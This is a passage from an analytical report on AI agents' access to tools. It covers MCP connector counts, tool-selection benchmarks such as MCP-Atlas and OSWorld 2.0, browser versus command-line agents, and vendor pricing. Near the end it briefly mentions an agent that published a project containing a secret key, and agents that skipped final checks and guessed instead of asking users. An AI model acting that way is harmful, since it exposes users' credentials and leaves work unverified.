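If the starting figure is the sum of several directories' totals, it should first be divided by about three, because Tang and colleagues found three listings per project. In that case, 1,000 listed tools represent only about 6 to 13 maintained capabilities.

This estimate counts tools as working if they were updated recently, so it wrongly excludes older tools that still work and includes recently updated ones that don't. It also leaves out remote servers with private source code, many of which vendors run and presumably maintain. The 19% coverage of vendors' APIs is not a reason to reduce the estimate further, because the missing operations were never among the 1,000 tools. The concentration of installs is not a reason either, because it affects how many agents have a capability but not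 whether the capability exists.

### What to track instead of the raw count

The raw count gives the right growth rate only if the usable share of tools stays constant. That share probably falls as developers run out of obvious tools to build and newcomers increasingly copy existing ones. Suppose the first 1,000 tools provide 44 capabilities and the next 1,000 add only 22. Doubling the number of tools has then increased the number of capabilities by half. If every doubling had the same effect and tools doubled every 5 months, capabilities would take about eight and a half months to double. Tang and colleagues have published only one snapshot, so the real relationship is unknown. Repeating their count with the same categories would measure it.

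The most useful way to track deployed capability would be to follow a fixed list of jobs, much as a price index follows a fixed basket of goods. A forecaster could choose a few hundred common office jobs, list the systems and operations each requires, and check every few months how many have a working, maintained tool for every step. Duplicate tools would not raise this count, and a job would not be counted if any step lacked a tool.

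The list should use the services that companies have, because a tool for a rival product doesn't help. It should record reading data and changing data separately, since official servers cover them unevenly. For the largest vendors, the forecaster could repeat Mastouri and colleagues' comparison each year to see whether the gaps are closing. Where a step has no dedicated tool, the list should note whether an agent could complete it through a browser or a command line.

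## Testing whether models can use the tools they are given

A working, maintained tool helps an agent only if the model picks it from the list and fills in its arguments correctly. The best models now complete close to 90% of multi-step test tasks when they choose from about fifteen tools. Longer lists make the tasks harder, and the software between the model and its tools can affect the result as much as a new model does.

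### How a large catalogue overloads a model

The tool list takes up part of the model's context, the limited amount of text it can process at once, measured in tokens (short words or pieces of words). *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (2026) describes a PayPal deployment in which the tool descriptions took up 140,200 tokens, or 70% of a 200,000-token context, before anyone had asked a question. The host also sends the list to the model again on every turn. Caching lowers the cost of resending it but doesn't free any context.

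A bigger catalogue also has more tools that resemble the right one. In *Beyond Static Tools* (2026), a study of tools for scientific problems, enlarging a library from 100 to 500 tools did not consistently help and sometimes lowered accuracy. Searches returned more near-matches, so the model had to distinguish between functions whose inputs differed only slightly.

The relevant number is how many tools are connected to one agent, not the million or more available publicly. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era*, a 2025 survey of 1,470 servers, found that most had four tools or fewer, although one had 256. Overload therefore usually comes from connecting many servers at once. At the time, OpenAI advised developers to aim for fewer than 20 functions.

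### Losses in older and newer models

Kate, Pedapati and colleagues (2025), in *LongFuncEval*, took questions from an existing benchmark and added irrelevant functions to the tool list, increasing it from about 49 tools to about 741. They reported performance losses of 7% to 85%, excluding the worst model, Mistral-large, which fell from 94% accuracy to zero on two of the three question sets. On the simplest set, GPT-4o scored 94% at best and 76% at worst, while Llama 3.1 70B went from 93% to 22%. The position of the right tool in the list also affected results, especially in long lists. These models are now old, so the figures are not a guide to current agents.

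The losses in *HumanMCP* (2026) are smaller, but its lists were shorter and its models were also small or old. Three models found the right tool about 10 percentage points less often among 100 tools than among 10.

Tang and colleagues tested a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, on 100 tasks from MCP-Atlas, first with about 15 tools per task and then with random tools added. It completed 61% of the tasks with the original lists, 64% with 30 extra tools and 54% with 50 extra. Irrelevant tools can't really have helped, so differences of a few points are probably noise, and the drop to 54% is only weak evidence that the longer lists overloaded the model. Tools similar to the right one might have done more harm than random ones.

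### Choosing between near-identical tools

When several tools perform the same operation, small details determine which one a model calls. In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) found 169 tools named `send_email` with 78 different sets of parameters. They then tested five recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on tools that were identical except for one field, and rotated the order of the tools.

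A model with no preference between two email tools would choose each half the time. Renaming the recipient field from `to` to `recipient_id` cut a tool's share to between 1% and 10%, but renaming it `receiver` left the share at 35% to 51%. The models may have taken `recipient_id` to mean an internal identifier rather than an email address. Models also called a tool more often when its description explained the parameters, and when tools differed only in their names, they often chose the first in the list. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) treats description quality as the main reason a model prefers one equivalent server to another, but Li and colleagues' experiment suggests that parameters matter more.

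These preferences do little harm when every candidate can do the job. When a request included a person to copy in and only one tool had a field for it, all five models chose that tool, even when it came second. The preferences become a problem when the metadata doesn't show an important difference between the tools, for example when the favoured tool has an expired login or nobody maintains it.

### Interference between tools from different makers

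Microsoft uses the term "tool-space interference" for cases where tools that work well separately make an agent less effective when combined. Its example is Magentic-One, a team of agents that can browse the web, run commands and write code. Adding GitHub's MCP server gives the team a third way to work on a GitHub project, alongside the website and the command line. If one agent switches to another branch (a separate line of changes to the code) on the website, the command line stays on the old one. Logging in to the server doesn't log the agents in on the website either. The agents can end up working on different versions of the project and spend extra steps finding out why.

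The survey found several other sources of trouble:

- 775 tools shared a name with a tool on another server, and 32 servers had a tool called `search`. Some agent software stops with an error when two names clash, while Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, adds a prefix to tell them apart.
- Half the tools that ran successfully returned 98 tokens or fewer, but 16 returned more than 128,000, enough to fill GPT-4o's entire context.
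- Of 5,983 results that servers had not marked as errors, GPT-4.1 judged that 3,536 described one. An agent that relies on the error flag would carry on as if the call had worked. Many servers needed logins that the automated test lacked, which probably inflated this number.

A company that builds an agent and its tools together can test for such clashes, but the developer of a public server doesn't know which models or other tools it will run alongside. Every new tool counts as a gain in a tally of tools, but it can make an agent less reliable if the agent already has a way to do the same job.

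### Benchmarks that run real MCP servers

Several benchmarks test models on real MCP servers rather than imitations. *LiveMCPBench* (2025) was a response to tests with only about ten servers. Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-Atlas*, compare it with their own benchmark and with others such as MCP-Universe, MCP-Bench, Toolathlon and MCPMark:

| Benchmark | Servers | Tools | Tasks | How it scores success |
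|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | 36 | 220 | 1,000 | A language model checks the answer against a list of facts |
| MCP-Universe | 11 | 133 | 231 | Programs check format and content, partly against live data |
| MCP-Bench | 28 | 250 | 104 | A language model grades the result as a whole |
| Toolathlon | 32 | 604 | 108 | Scripts check the result |
| MCPMark | 5 | about 50 | 127 | Scripts check the result |
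| LiveMCPBench | 70 | 527 | 95 | A language model grades the result as a whole |

Each MCP-Atlas task gives the model between 6 and 37 tools, and the model needs about four of them on average. The request never names a tool. In one example from Scale Labs, which runs the benchmark's leaderboard, a user asks for the abstract of a paper on advertising controls and the date and location of their company's most engaging campaign. GLM 4.5 found the paper but looked for the campaign in the wrong data source, so it got two of the five facts in the correct answer and scored 0.4, below the 0.75 needed to pass.

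The first version of *MCP-Atlas* reported pass rates above 50% for the top models, and Claude Opus 4.5 later led with 62.3%. In late October 2026 the leaders were Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 with 88.1%, Claude Fable 5.1 with 87.2% and Claude Opus 5 with 85.8%. Each score has a margin of error of about two points, so their order is uncertain. The list didn't include GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon, so the best available model may score higher.

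Some of these scores may be too high. In the paper's tests of 20 earlier models, 19 did better on the 500 public tasks than on the 500 private ones, by up to 9.6 points. Bandi and colleagues treat this as a reason to check whether models had already seen the public tasks, not as proof that they had. The benchmark scores only the final answer, so it tests finding information better than it tests changing records.

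The same study used automated diagnosis to classify about 6,900 failures. Problems with tool calls accounted for 37%, including calls with bad arguments and cases where the model never called a tool. The other 63% were failures of understanding or reasoning, such as stopping too early or combining results incorrectly. Claude Opus 4.7 failed about 21% of tasks, but only 1.7% of those failures came from choosing the wrong tool, or roughly one task in 280. So when the list of tools is short, a strong model rarely fails because it chose the wrong one.

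### Searching for tools on demand

One remedy for overload is to keep most tool descriptions out of the context. The model enters a few words, such as "create invoice", into a search tool provided by the host. The host then loads the descriptions of the best matches, and the model calls one of them. Anthropic recommends this when an agent has ten or more tools, or when their descriptions exceed 10,000 tokens. With fewer tools, the extra step may not be worth the delay.

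*Advanced Tool Use on the Claude Developer Platform*, snowan's notes on Anthropic's features, reports that tool search cut token use by 85% and raised Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 49% to 74%. Opus 4 is a 2025 model, and newer models may gain less.

Models that search for tools can also fail because the right tool doesn't appear in the results. In *Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models* (2026), searches for GitHub tools always returned a correct match in the top two results, helped by distinctive terms such as "pull request". For time and weather tools, the top result was correct only 65% of the time.

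In *Beyond Plain MCP*, Rai (2026) tested a related method in which a separate small model selects the tools. Three open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, attempted 119 tasks on simulated servers with 42 tools. The selector chose every necessary tool in 97.5% of tasks and reduced token use by 38% to 52%. The success rate rose from 36% to 56% for the weakest model, Nemotron 3 Nano, but did not improve for the other two.

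### Calling tools from code

Tool results also fill the context, because each one normally passes through the model before the next call. Code-based calling avoids this:

1. The model looks up the tools it needs and receives a stub for each, a short description in the form of code.
2. It writes a script that calls the tools and filters or combines their results.
3. The script runs in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the system.
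4. Only the script's final output returns to the model.

To find which people exceeded a travel budget, for example, a script could read 2,000 expense records and return three names. Rai found that this method used 70% to 90% fewer tokens than ordinary tool calls. Its effect on success depended heavily on whether the stubs stated what each tool returns, such as a list of invoices with amounts and dates:

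| Model | Ordinary calls | Code, return format stated | Code, return format not stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 86.6% | 89.1% | 66.4% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 36.1% | 55.5% | 16.0% |

Gemma's gain over ordinary calls is too small to distinguish from chance. Without the return formats, Gemma and Nemotron did much worse than with ordinary calls, presumably because a script has to handle data that the model hasn't seen yet. Adding the tool selector to code-based calling produced no clear further gain for any of the three models.

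Rai, an independent researcher working alone, wrote the return formats by hand, and the 119 tasks came from only 21 templates. The exact sizes of these effects may not carry over to real servers or stronger models. Anthropic's tests do suggest that stronger models benefit from a similar technique. In *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering*, filtering web results improved the performance of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 by an average of 11% on two search benchmarks, with 24% fewer input tokens.

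### Ordering tools by function

Tang and colleagues used their catalogue of capabilities to arrange each task's tools in a tree. The model starts with broad categories, opens only the relevant branches and selects from the tools it reaches. Both versions of the test offered the same tools and differed only in how the tools were arranged and how the model chose among them.

All four models completed more tasks with the tree, by 1 to 9 percentage points. The largest gain was 12 points, from 54% to 66%, when GPT-5.6 Luna had 50 extra tools. Luna gained 9 points with the original lists but nothing with 30 extra tools. The results suggest that ordering helps somewhat, but they don't establish that the benefit grows steadily with the size of the list.

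### Separating model failures from tool failures

If an agent fails to record a supplier's payment, the model may have chosen the wrong tool, or the accounting company may have changed its API. A tester can narrow down the cause by changing one thing at a time.

A tester can run a known correct sequence of calls without the model. MCP-Atlas has such a sequence for every task. If the sequence no longer works, the likely cause is an expired login, a changed API or an outage.

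If the sequence works, the tester can examine the agent's own calls. A call that breaks the tool's published schema suggests a problem with the model, while a valid call that fails suggests a problem with the tool. Because many servers don't flag their errors, the tester also has to read results that appear successful.

The next check is to improve the description and run the same model again. Nemotron rose from 16% to 55.5% after Rai added return formats, which shows how much of an apparent model failure can come from poor documentation.

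Finally, the tester can offer only the tools the job requires. With code-based calling, this raised Gemma's success from 89% to 100%, so finding and choosing tools was probably its main remaining difficulty. Nemotron reached only 68%, which suggests that most of its failures had other causes. This test also makes planning somewhat easier, because a list of only the required tools reveals part of the plan.

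Whether a tool description is adequate depends partly on the model using it. Qwen succeeded almost as often without the return formats, though the same stubs were nearly useless to another model. Better models can therefore make more tools usable, even if nobody publishes new ones or repairs those that exist.

Benchmarks exclude many tool failures. Bandi and colleagues fix the server versions and confirm that each task is solvable, and Scale Labs retries calls after temporary errors. The 88% score on MCP-Atlas therefore doesn't reflect many of the failures an office agent encounters when its logins expire or its vendors change their software.

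### Where a benchmark gain comes from

In April 2026 Scale Labs upgraded the model that judges answers, added the retries and replaced a limit of 20 turns with a limit of 100 tool calls. Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 62.3% to 69.8% with the same weights, though its reasoning settings may also have changed. Comparing the original 62.3% with today's 88.1% would therefore overstate how much newer models have improved.

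Scores under the revised method are easier to compare. Successive Claude Opus models scored 69.8% (4.5), 76.8% (4.6), 79.1% (4.7), 82.2% (4.8) and 85.8% (5) with the same tools and similar software. Most of that 16-point rise probably comes from improvements in the models, although Scale Labs did not run all of them at the same reasoning setting.

Testing old and new models with old and new software gives a clearer answer. Tang and colleagues did this for two successive OpenAI models:

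| Model | Flat list | Ordered by function |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 58% | 66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 66% | 68% |

Starting from GPT-5.4 with a flat list, switching to a newer model adds 8 points and switching to the ordered list also adds 8, but making both changes adds 10 points rather than 16. These differences are uncertain because each combination was tested on 100 tasks, but an overlap is plausible because a better model needs less help finding tools. A forecaster who projects model gains and software gains separately, then adds them, may count some progress twice.

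## General-purpose tools against specialized connectors

A better model can make a connector easier to use, but it can also make the connector unnecessary if the model can do the job just as well with a browser or a command line. This is the strongest objection to using the supply of tools to forecast what agents can do.

### The substitution argument

The argument has four premises:

1. Every service an agent needs already has an interface that a general-purpose tool can operate, such as a web page, a desktop program or a documented API.
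2. A good enough model completes as many tasks through that interface as it would through a connector.
3. This general route is cheap and fast enough for the task to be worth doing.
4. The service and the user allow the agent to use it.

If all four hold for a task, a new connector doesn't increase the share of such tasks that agents complete. Better models can't create a missing interface or grant a missing permission, but they can raise completion rates and lower costs. Researchers have measured completion rates and costs by giving agents the same tasks through different interfaces.

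### Browsers against APIs, 2024 to 2026

*Beyond Browsing* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4o on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites. An agent that could only browse completed 14.8% of the tasks. One that called the sites' APIs from code completed 29.2%, and one that could do both completed 38.9%. When the task was to count one programmer's commits to a project, the browsing agent scrolled until it ran out of steps, while the API agent needed three lines of code.

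The API agent did best on sites with good APIs. On GitLab, a site for software projects with 988 API operations, it completed 43.9% of tasks. On a copy of Reddit with only 18 operations, it completed 9.4%, rising to 18.9% after the researchers wrote 13 more operations. In a sample of 100 tasks from the whole benchmark, half were impossible through APIs alone.

The gap was smaller in *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (Steiner, Peeters and Bizer, 2025), a later study that used 91 shopping tasks in four simulated shops. Across four models, agents completed an average of 62% of tasks through MCP and 57% through web pages. MCP was also faster, at 62 seconds per task against 291, and cheaper, at $0.27 against $0.52. Some of its advantage may come from better search, because the MCP servers matched products by meaning while the browsing agent used the shops' ordinary search boxes.

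The most informative comparison is *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the software company ServiceNow. It uses 729 tasks on three business platforms: ServiceNow's own, GitLab, and ERPNext, which companies use for accounts, stock and orders. One agent used popular open-source MCP servers, another used a browser, and a third called the platforms' APIs from a command line. The table gives the share of tasks completed and the average cost per task.

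| Model | MCP servers | Browser | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.9% ($0.51) | 72.2% ($3.29) | 72.7% ($0.56) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.2% ($0.58) | 79.9% ($3.97) | 78.7% ($1.22) |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.8% ($0.23) | 73.4% ($0.43) | 73.5% ($0.19) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% ($0.11) | 68.9% ($0.69) | 77.5% ($0.09) |

The GitLab tasks came from WebArena, so the results can be roughly compared with those from 2024. The success rate of browsing agents rose from 12.8% to between 81% and 85%, while that of agents that called the API from code rose from 43.9% to between 71% and 80%. The researchers changed how they checked the answers, so the exact gains are unreliable, but browsing agents no longer have a large disadvantage on this site.

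The specialized connectors did badly mainly because they lacked operations the tasks required. The MCP server for ServiceNow had 83 narrow tools, and agents using it completed 12% to 19% of tasks. The one for ERPNext had seven general tools, which could do things like create or update any type of record, and agents using it completed more than half. When Bechard and colleagues gave the agent a single tool that could call any API operation, it closed nearly the whole performance gap. MCP itself was therefore not the problem, and a vendor's own server with full coverage might do much better than these. A census of tools would be misleading here, because it would credit ServiceNow with almost twelve times as many tools as ERPNext even though agents completed fewer tasks with them.

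### Adding a second route

The clearest test of the substitution argument is to give API access to an agent that already has a browser. In 2024, this raised the success rate from 14.8% to 38.9%. Bechard and colleagues added a command line to a browser agent, which raised Opus 4.6's success rate from 79.9% to 81.4% and left Sonnet 4.6's at about 72%. With these models, the addition mainly saved money, cutting the cost per task by more than 40% for both.

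Most of these tasks took only a few API calls on one system, so the result may not carry over to harder work. Of the 330 ServiceNow tasks, Sonnet 4.6 completed 55 only from the command line and 51 only in the browser. Picking the better route for every task would have produced a larger gain, bringing it to 89%. Some of that difference is probably chance, since an agent doesn't complete the same tasks on every run. But Sonnet also chose poorly between the two routes, making 82% of its calls in the browser even though its instructions favoured the command line for working with data. It used 30 to 50 browser actions to filter a list that the command-line agent could filter in a few calls.

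Tests on desktop software have found larger gains. In *CUA-Universe* (2026), adding a command line to a screen-control agent let it complete 41 more of 244 tasks, a gain of 17 percentage points. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025) found that adding MCP tools to screen control improved accuracy and reduced the number of steps for most models. But *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) found that even strong models called the tools on only 36.3% of tasks. *ToolCUA* (2026) reports that agents are often confused when they have both screen actions and tools. Developers can train models to choose better between the two, so some of the benefit of existing connectors may come only with later models.

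Whether agents do better with screen control or the command line depends on the tasks. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared the two on 343 desktop tasks that could be done with either. The two screen agents had higher pass rates but were slower, averaging 288 and 622 seconds against 141 for the command-line agent. On 45 phone tasks chosen to suit the command line, *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) found that every command-line agent beat every screen agent. The best command-line agent completed 68.9% of the tasks, but it ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and the screen agents used much smaller models, so the interface accounts for only part of the gap.

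### Computer-use benchmarks

These comparisons mostly use short tasks, which agents now do well using the screen alone. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a set of desktop tasks from a benchmark where a typical task takes a person about two minutes.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from the XLANG Lab, has 108 tasks that take a person a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim on an old web portal. It has to follow a guide, match receipts to bank records, recover employee details from an earlier report, and react to an email that arrives while it works.

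The benchmark has two scores. Full completion counts only tasks the agent gets entirely right, while partial scoring gives credit for each of about 27 checkpoints per task. At launch in June 2026, the best agent, running on Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. OpenAI reports a partial score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026.

Astra's figure should therefore be compared with 54.8%, not 20.6%. We can't tell from it how many tasks Astra finished, because agents with similar partial scores can differ on full completion. At launch, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 both had partial scores of about 49%, but GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% of tasks and Opus 4.7 completed 18.2%. Full completion is the better measure for forecasting deployed capability, because somebody has to find and finish whatever the agent left undone.

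Task length and cost both seriously limited agents at launch. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, but none that take more than 163 minutes. The best agent cost about $72 per attempt. At a 20.6% completion rate, that is about $350 per finished task, which is probably more than most office workers earn in 1.6 hours.

The researchers found that agents handled basic screen control and coding well, but forgot constraints, missed new information, guessed instead of asking the user, and skipped final checks. More connectors would not have fixed most of these failures, because an agent that forgets a spending limit while using a screen will also forget it while using an API. This supports the view that improving models matters more than adding connectors, at least for long jobs on systems that agents can already use.

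OSWorld 2.0, however, tests more than screen control. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, APIs and files, while Opus 4.7 split its effort about equally between those and the screen. The benchmark also runs its own copies of websites, partly to avoid changing layouts and anti-bot blocks. A high score is evidence that a model can do the work, but not that real services would give it access.

### Command-line programs against MCP servers

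During 2025 and 2026, developers also argued over whether agents need MCP servers when they can run ordinary command-line programs. For example, an agent can open a pull request (a proposed change to a project) on GitHub by calling a tool on GitHub's MCP server or by running a command with `gh`, GitHub's command-line program.

Supporters of the command line argue that it uses fewer tokens than MCP and is more familiar to models. Many hosts resend every MCP tool description on each turn, while an agent with a command line needs only a short description of the command line itself. Practitioners have estimated that MCP uses between 3 and 35 times as many tokens, though they gave too little detail for anyone to reproduce the figures. Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, trace the familiarity argument to Steinberger, who created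 the open-source agent OpenClaw. He argues that models have been trained on decades of manuals, tutorials and scripts for command-line programs, but on far fewer MCP tool descriptions. A model can also learn a new program by reading its built-in help.

The case for MCP is mostly about control. *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* (2026) compares the two on 14 points and favours the command line for setup, speed and cost, but MCP for security, governance and use at scale. By default, an agent can use all of a command-line program's functions, while an MCP server offers only the operations its developer has declared. MCP's structured results are also easier for other software to process reliably. These benefits matter more to a company with thousands of employees than to a programmer working alone, which may partly explain why the two sides disagree.

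Alier Forment and colleagues tested the claim about token use with one GitHub task. The agent had to find an issue, create a branch, apply and commit a change, open a pull request and count some files. They ran it with five models and seven agent programs, the software that connects a model to its tools. In 13 direct comparisons, MCP used between 0.43 and 29 times as many tokens as the command line, with a median of 0.93. These results are too scattered to show that either generally uses fewer tokens. Each failed in three of 19 runs.

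The choice of agent program mattered more. Two minimal programs without MCP support completed all eight of their runs using between a twenty-eighth and a fifth as many tokens as the other five programs, even when those five had no MCP server attached. Among the programs that used MCP, the one that loaded tool descriptions on demand needed about a third as many tokens as the four that sent all 44 descriptions every time. It also differed from them in other ways, so loading on demand may not explain the whole difference.

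Shi, Pang and Li (2026), in *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*, isolated the effect of format by offering models the same operations either as MCP tools or as commands. On simulated household tasks, the small model Qwen3-14B scored 20.1% with MCP and 56.7% with commands. On shopping tasks, MCP scored higher, 64.4 to 59.5. The better format also varied among the six models, so neither format has a general advantage.

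The dispute matters less to the substitution argument than it seems. GitHub built `gh` for its own service, so `gh` is as much a connector as GitHub's MCP server. On ServiceNow, the command-line agent running Sonnet 4.6 used a general program, `curl`, for 97% of its calls, but it still depended on an API the vendor had built. If developers move from MCP servers to command-line programs, counts of MCP servers will understate the supply of connectors. If agents call APIs directly, the number and quality of APIs will matter more than the number of connectors.

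Agents may not always have to wait for vendors to publish an API. *Internal APIs Are All You Need* (2026) proposes that agents find the undocumented APIs that websites use to run their own pages, and share what they find. This could quickly give agents access to more websites, but a vendor can presumably change an undocumented API without warning.

### Permissions and records

An agent that browses with a user's login can usually do whatever that user can do. A connector can have narrower rights, such as permission to read invoices but not approve them. It can also leave a clearer record, since one entry that gives the operation, the amount and the recipient is easier to audit than forty clicks and screenshots.

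Stein considers narrow tools easier to govern because their uses and risks are clear. A browser, by contrast, can download either a file the user needs or malware. Claude Code users can allow or block a specific narrow tool in advance, but potentially risky general-purpose actions, such as fetching data from a website, require review as they arise.

Connectors can limit what an agent does, but so can API keys with restricted rights. The service's permission system enforces those restrictions, so they apply even when an agent calls the API from a command line. Connectors are therefore better at limiting an agent only where general-purpose tools have no equivalent controls.

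Bechard and colleagues checked every request that changed data in their tests and found that agents with broad access, through either the browser or the command line, rarely made unintended changes. But longer tasks give an agent more chances to do harm. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, an agent published a software project without noticing that its files contained a secret key.

### General-purpose tools in use

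Download figures show that developers already rely heavily on general-purpose tools. In Stein's data, these tools rose from 41% to 50% of MCP server downloads between November 2024 and February 2026. About 95% of those downloads were of tools that can take actions, such as controlling a browser or running code. General-purpose servers remained at about 21% of all published servers, so a larger share of supply does not explain the rise.

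An earlier analysis published by O'Reilly (2025) found a similar concentration in a sample of 2,874 servers. Two browser tools, Browser Use and Playwright, were among the ten servers with the most GitHub stars. The analysis attributes their popularity partly to services that have no usable API or restrict access to it, so a browser is the simplest and sometimes the only way to use those services.

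The rise in general-purpose tools' share from 41% to 50% is modest evidence that they are replacing specialized connectors. Total downloads grew more than a hundredfold over roughly the same period, so downloads of specialized servers also grew many times over, which would be surprising if they were already being replaced. The classification is also uncertain, since human experts agreed with the language model's label on only 72% of servers.

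Download counts also exclude the command lines built into coding agents and the ready-made connectors in chatbot apps, so general-purpose tools' true share of use could be well above or below 50%.

### When connector counts stop mattering

Even a perfect model would sometimes need a connector. Some internal systems have neither a screen that an agent can operate nor a documented API, so somebody has to build a connector for them. Some services block automated browsers but accept agents through an approved connector. A company may refuse to give an agent an employee's full access but agree to a connector with limited permissions.

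High volume also favours direct access to the data. At the prices Bechard and colleagues measured for Opus 4.6, 10,000 tasks a month would cost about $39,700 in a browser and $12,200 through an API from the command line. Cheaper models would reduce both costs, but a browser agent would still have to load and read pages designed for people. If the service has a good API, an agent can achieve this saving without a specialized connector.

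Connectors lose their advantage when a task is occasional, when the vendor's API is well documented, or when the connector covers only a small part of the service. They can also be worse than a browser for work done mainly through a graphical interface. In ServiceNow, an administrator can act as another user with two clicks in a browser. When the command-line agent tried to do this, it called what looked like the right API operation and received a success message, but nothing changed. ServiceNow's drag-and-drop editor for automated workflows has no public API equivalent.

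The number of connectors stops mattering for a set of jobs when agents are able and allowed to do every step with general-purpose tools, those tools succeed about as often as connectors would, and using them costs less than the work is worth. A forecaster can test this by giving an agent a browser and a command line, running the jobs with and without connectors, and comparing how many the agent completes each way.

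Many simple tasks in widely used business software probably already come close to meeting this condition. Long jobs are less certain, because one step without a permitted route stops the whole job. A new connector for a service that agents can already use should therefore mainly save money and time. A connector for a service they could not previously enter may let them complete jobs that no improvement in the model would have made possible.

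## Why software vendors open their services to agents

Whether an agent gets permitted access to a service depends mainly on the company that runs it. A connector can help the vendor keep customers who want to use agents, bring in new usage, and sell access to its data. But the vendor can also lose paid accounts, advertising revenue and direct contact with its customers. Whether the gains outweigh the losses depends on how the vendor makes its money, so forecasting the supply of tools requires looking at pricing.

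### Usage and retention at Atlassian

Atlassian makes Jira, which teams use to track work, and Confluence, which they use to store documents. Atlassian reports that its MCP server has more than one million monthly users and handles more than five million tool calls each working day, less than six months after its general release. That is about 105 calls per user per month, assuming 21 working days. Nearly a third of the calls write data, for example by creating a Jira work item. About 44% of the users work outside software teams, and more than half belong to enterprise customers.

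Atlassian has a commercial reason to want agents to add records to its products. Each new record adds to its map of how a company's projects, people and documents are connected. This should improve the answers that the next agent gets and so encourage more use. A customer with years of these records would presumably also find it harder to leave.

The company also reports that retention is up in every cohort. This seems to mean that people who start using the server keep using it, which does not show that the server stops customers from cancelling their subscriptions. Customers who connect agents were probably among the most enthusiastic already. A better test would compare renewal rates for similar customers with and without the server, but nobody seems to have published one.

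Vendors pay for extra capacity as this traffic grows, although the July 2026 version of MCP made such growth cheaper to handle. At Railway, a software hosting company, daily MCP users rose by more than 500% between July and August 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation.

### Seat prices and usage prices

Many business software vendors charge by the seat, a regular fee for each employee with an account. Salesforce, which sells software for managing sales and customer service, led the industry's move to this model about 25 years ago. 董's *Salesforce为例，AI改变软件“定价模式”*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, explains why agents undermine this model. Employees who give their work to an agent such as Claude spend less time in the vendor's application, so their employer has less reason to pay for each person's account.

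As an illustration, suppose a customer pays for 100 seats at $30 a month and drops 60 of them because agents now do the work. The vendor loses $1,800 a month. If the agents make 100,000 calls a month, the vendor recovers the money by charging 1.8 cents a call. The price it needs depends heavily on the number of calls:

| Seats dropped | Monthly revenue lost | Price per call at 10,000 calls | At 100,000 calls | At 1,000,000 calls |
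|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $600 | 6 cents | 0.6 cents | 0.06 cents |
| 60 | $1,800 | 18 cents | 1.8 cents | 0.18 cents |
| 90 | $2,700 | 27 cents | 2.7 cents | 0.27 cents |

At Atlassian's average rate, 100 users would make only about 10,500 calls a month, and the vendor would need to charge 17 cents a call. Agents that run all day without a user would make far more calls, so the price per call could be much lower. The table leaves out the cost of serving the calls and any saving from supporting fewer people.

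When the vendor breaks even, the customer still pays $3,000 for software, so its savings have to come from staff time. A customer that expected a smaller bill may object.

The calculation also attributes all 60 lost seats to the connector. If the vendor would have lost 40 of them anyway, because agents could already do that work through a browser, it loses only 20 seats to the connector, or $600 a month, and the break-even price falls to 0.6 cents. As agents get better at using ordinary web pages, a vendor saves fewer seats by withholding a connector, unless it can also keep agents off those pages.

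Salesforce's prices give a rough comparison. Constellation Research's *Salesforce revamps Agentforce pricing with Flex Credits* (2025) reports that customers pay $500 for 100,000 credits, and that each action by Agentforce, Salesforce's own AI agent, uses 20 credits, or 10 cents. At that price, 18,000 actions a month would replace the $1,800. But an Agentforce action includes the work of Salesforce's agent, so it isn't equivalent to a single call from an outside agent.

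Other vendors mix the two models or charge for results. Frontier's *Salesforce and monday.com Shift AI Agent Pricing Beyond Seats* (2026) reports that monday.com, which sells project-management software, now charges for seats plus AI credits. Pegasystems, HubSpot, Zendesk and Salesforce have adopted prices that apply only when AI resolves a customer's case, according to TechTarget's *Salesforce productizes its own customer service AI agent for users*. Salesforce doesn't charge if the customer abandons the conversation, goes on to talk to a human or gives negative feedback.

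Charging for results can lead to disputes about who produced them. 董 notes that the payments company Stripe has warned that a rise in sales may come from a marketing campaign or the season. Connectors make it harder to assign credit, because the outside agent does part of the work and the vendor sees only the calls it receives. Charging by the call or by the seat is probably more practical for connectors.

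### Salesforce opens its platform

In April 2026 Salesforce launched Headless 360, which lets agents use its platform without going through its screens. Salesforce offers each capability as an API, an MCP tool or a command-line command. The Indian Express' *What is Headless 360* counts more than 60 new MCP tools. It explains that customers could already connect agents through standard APIs or their own connectors, but that this could be slow and technically difficult. In *Salesforce's Headless 360*, Barry describes the launch as exposing every capability, but Salesforce at one point promised only those that agents need most. In August Salesforce extended Headless 360 to more of its products.

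Salesforce executives said they were following their customers. In Computer Weekly's *TDX 2026* (2026), one explains that the administrators and developers who adapt Salesforce for each company were moving much of their work to coding agents. Salesforce was also under pressure from investors who feared that AI would make subscription software obsolete. *Salesforce’s Headless 360 monetization play could give CIOs a familiar budgeting headache* (2026) notes that vendors had fought for years to keep users inside their applications, and reports that Salesforce told investors it saw the new agent access as a source of revenue.

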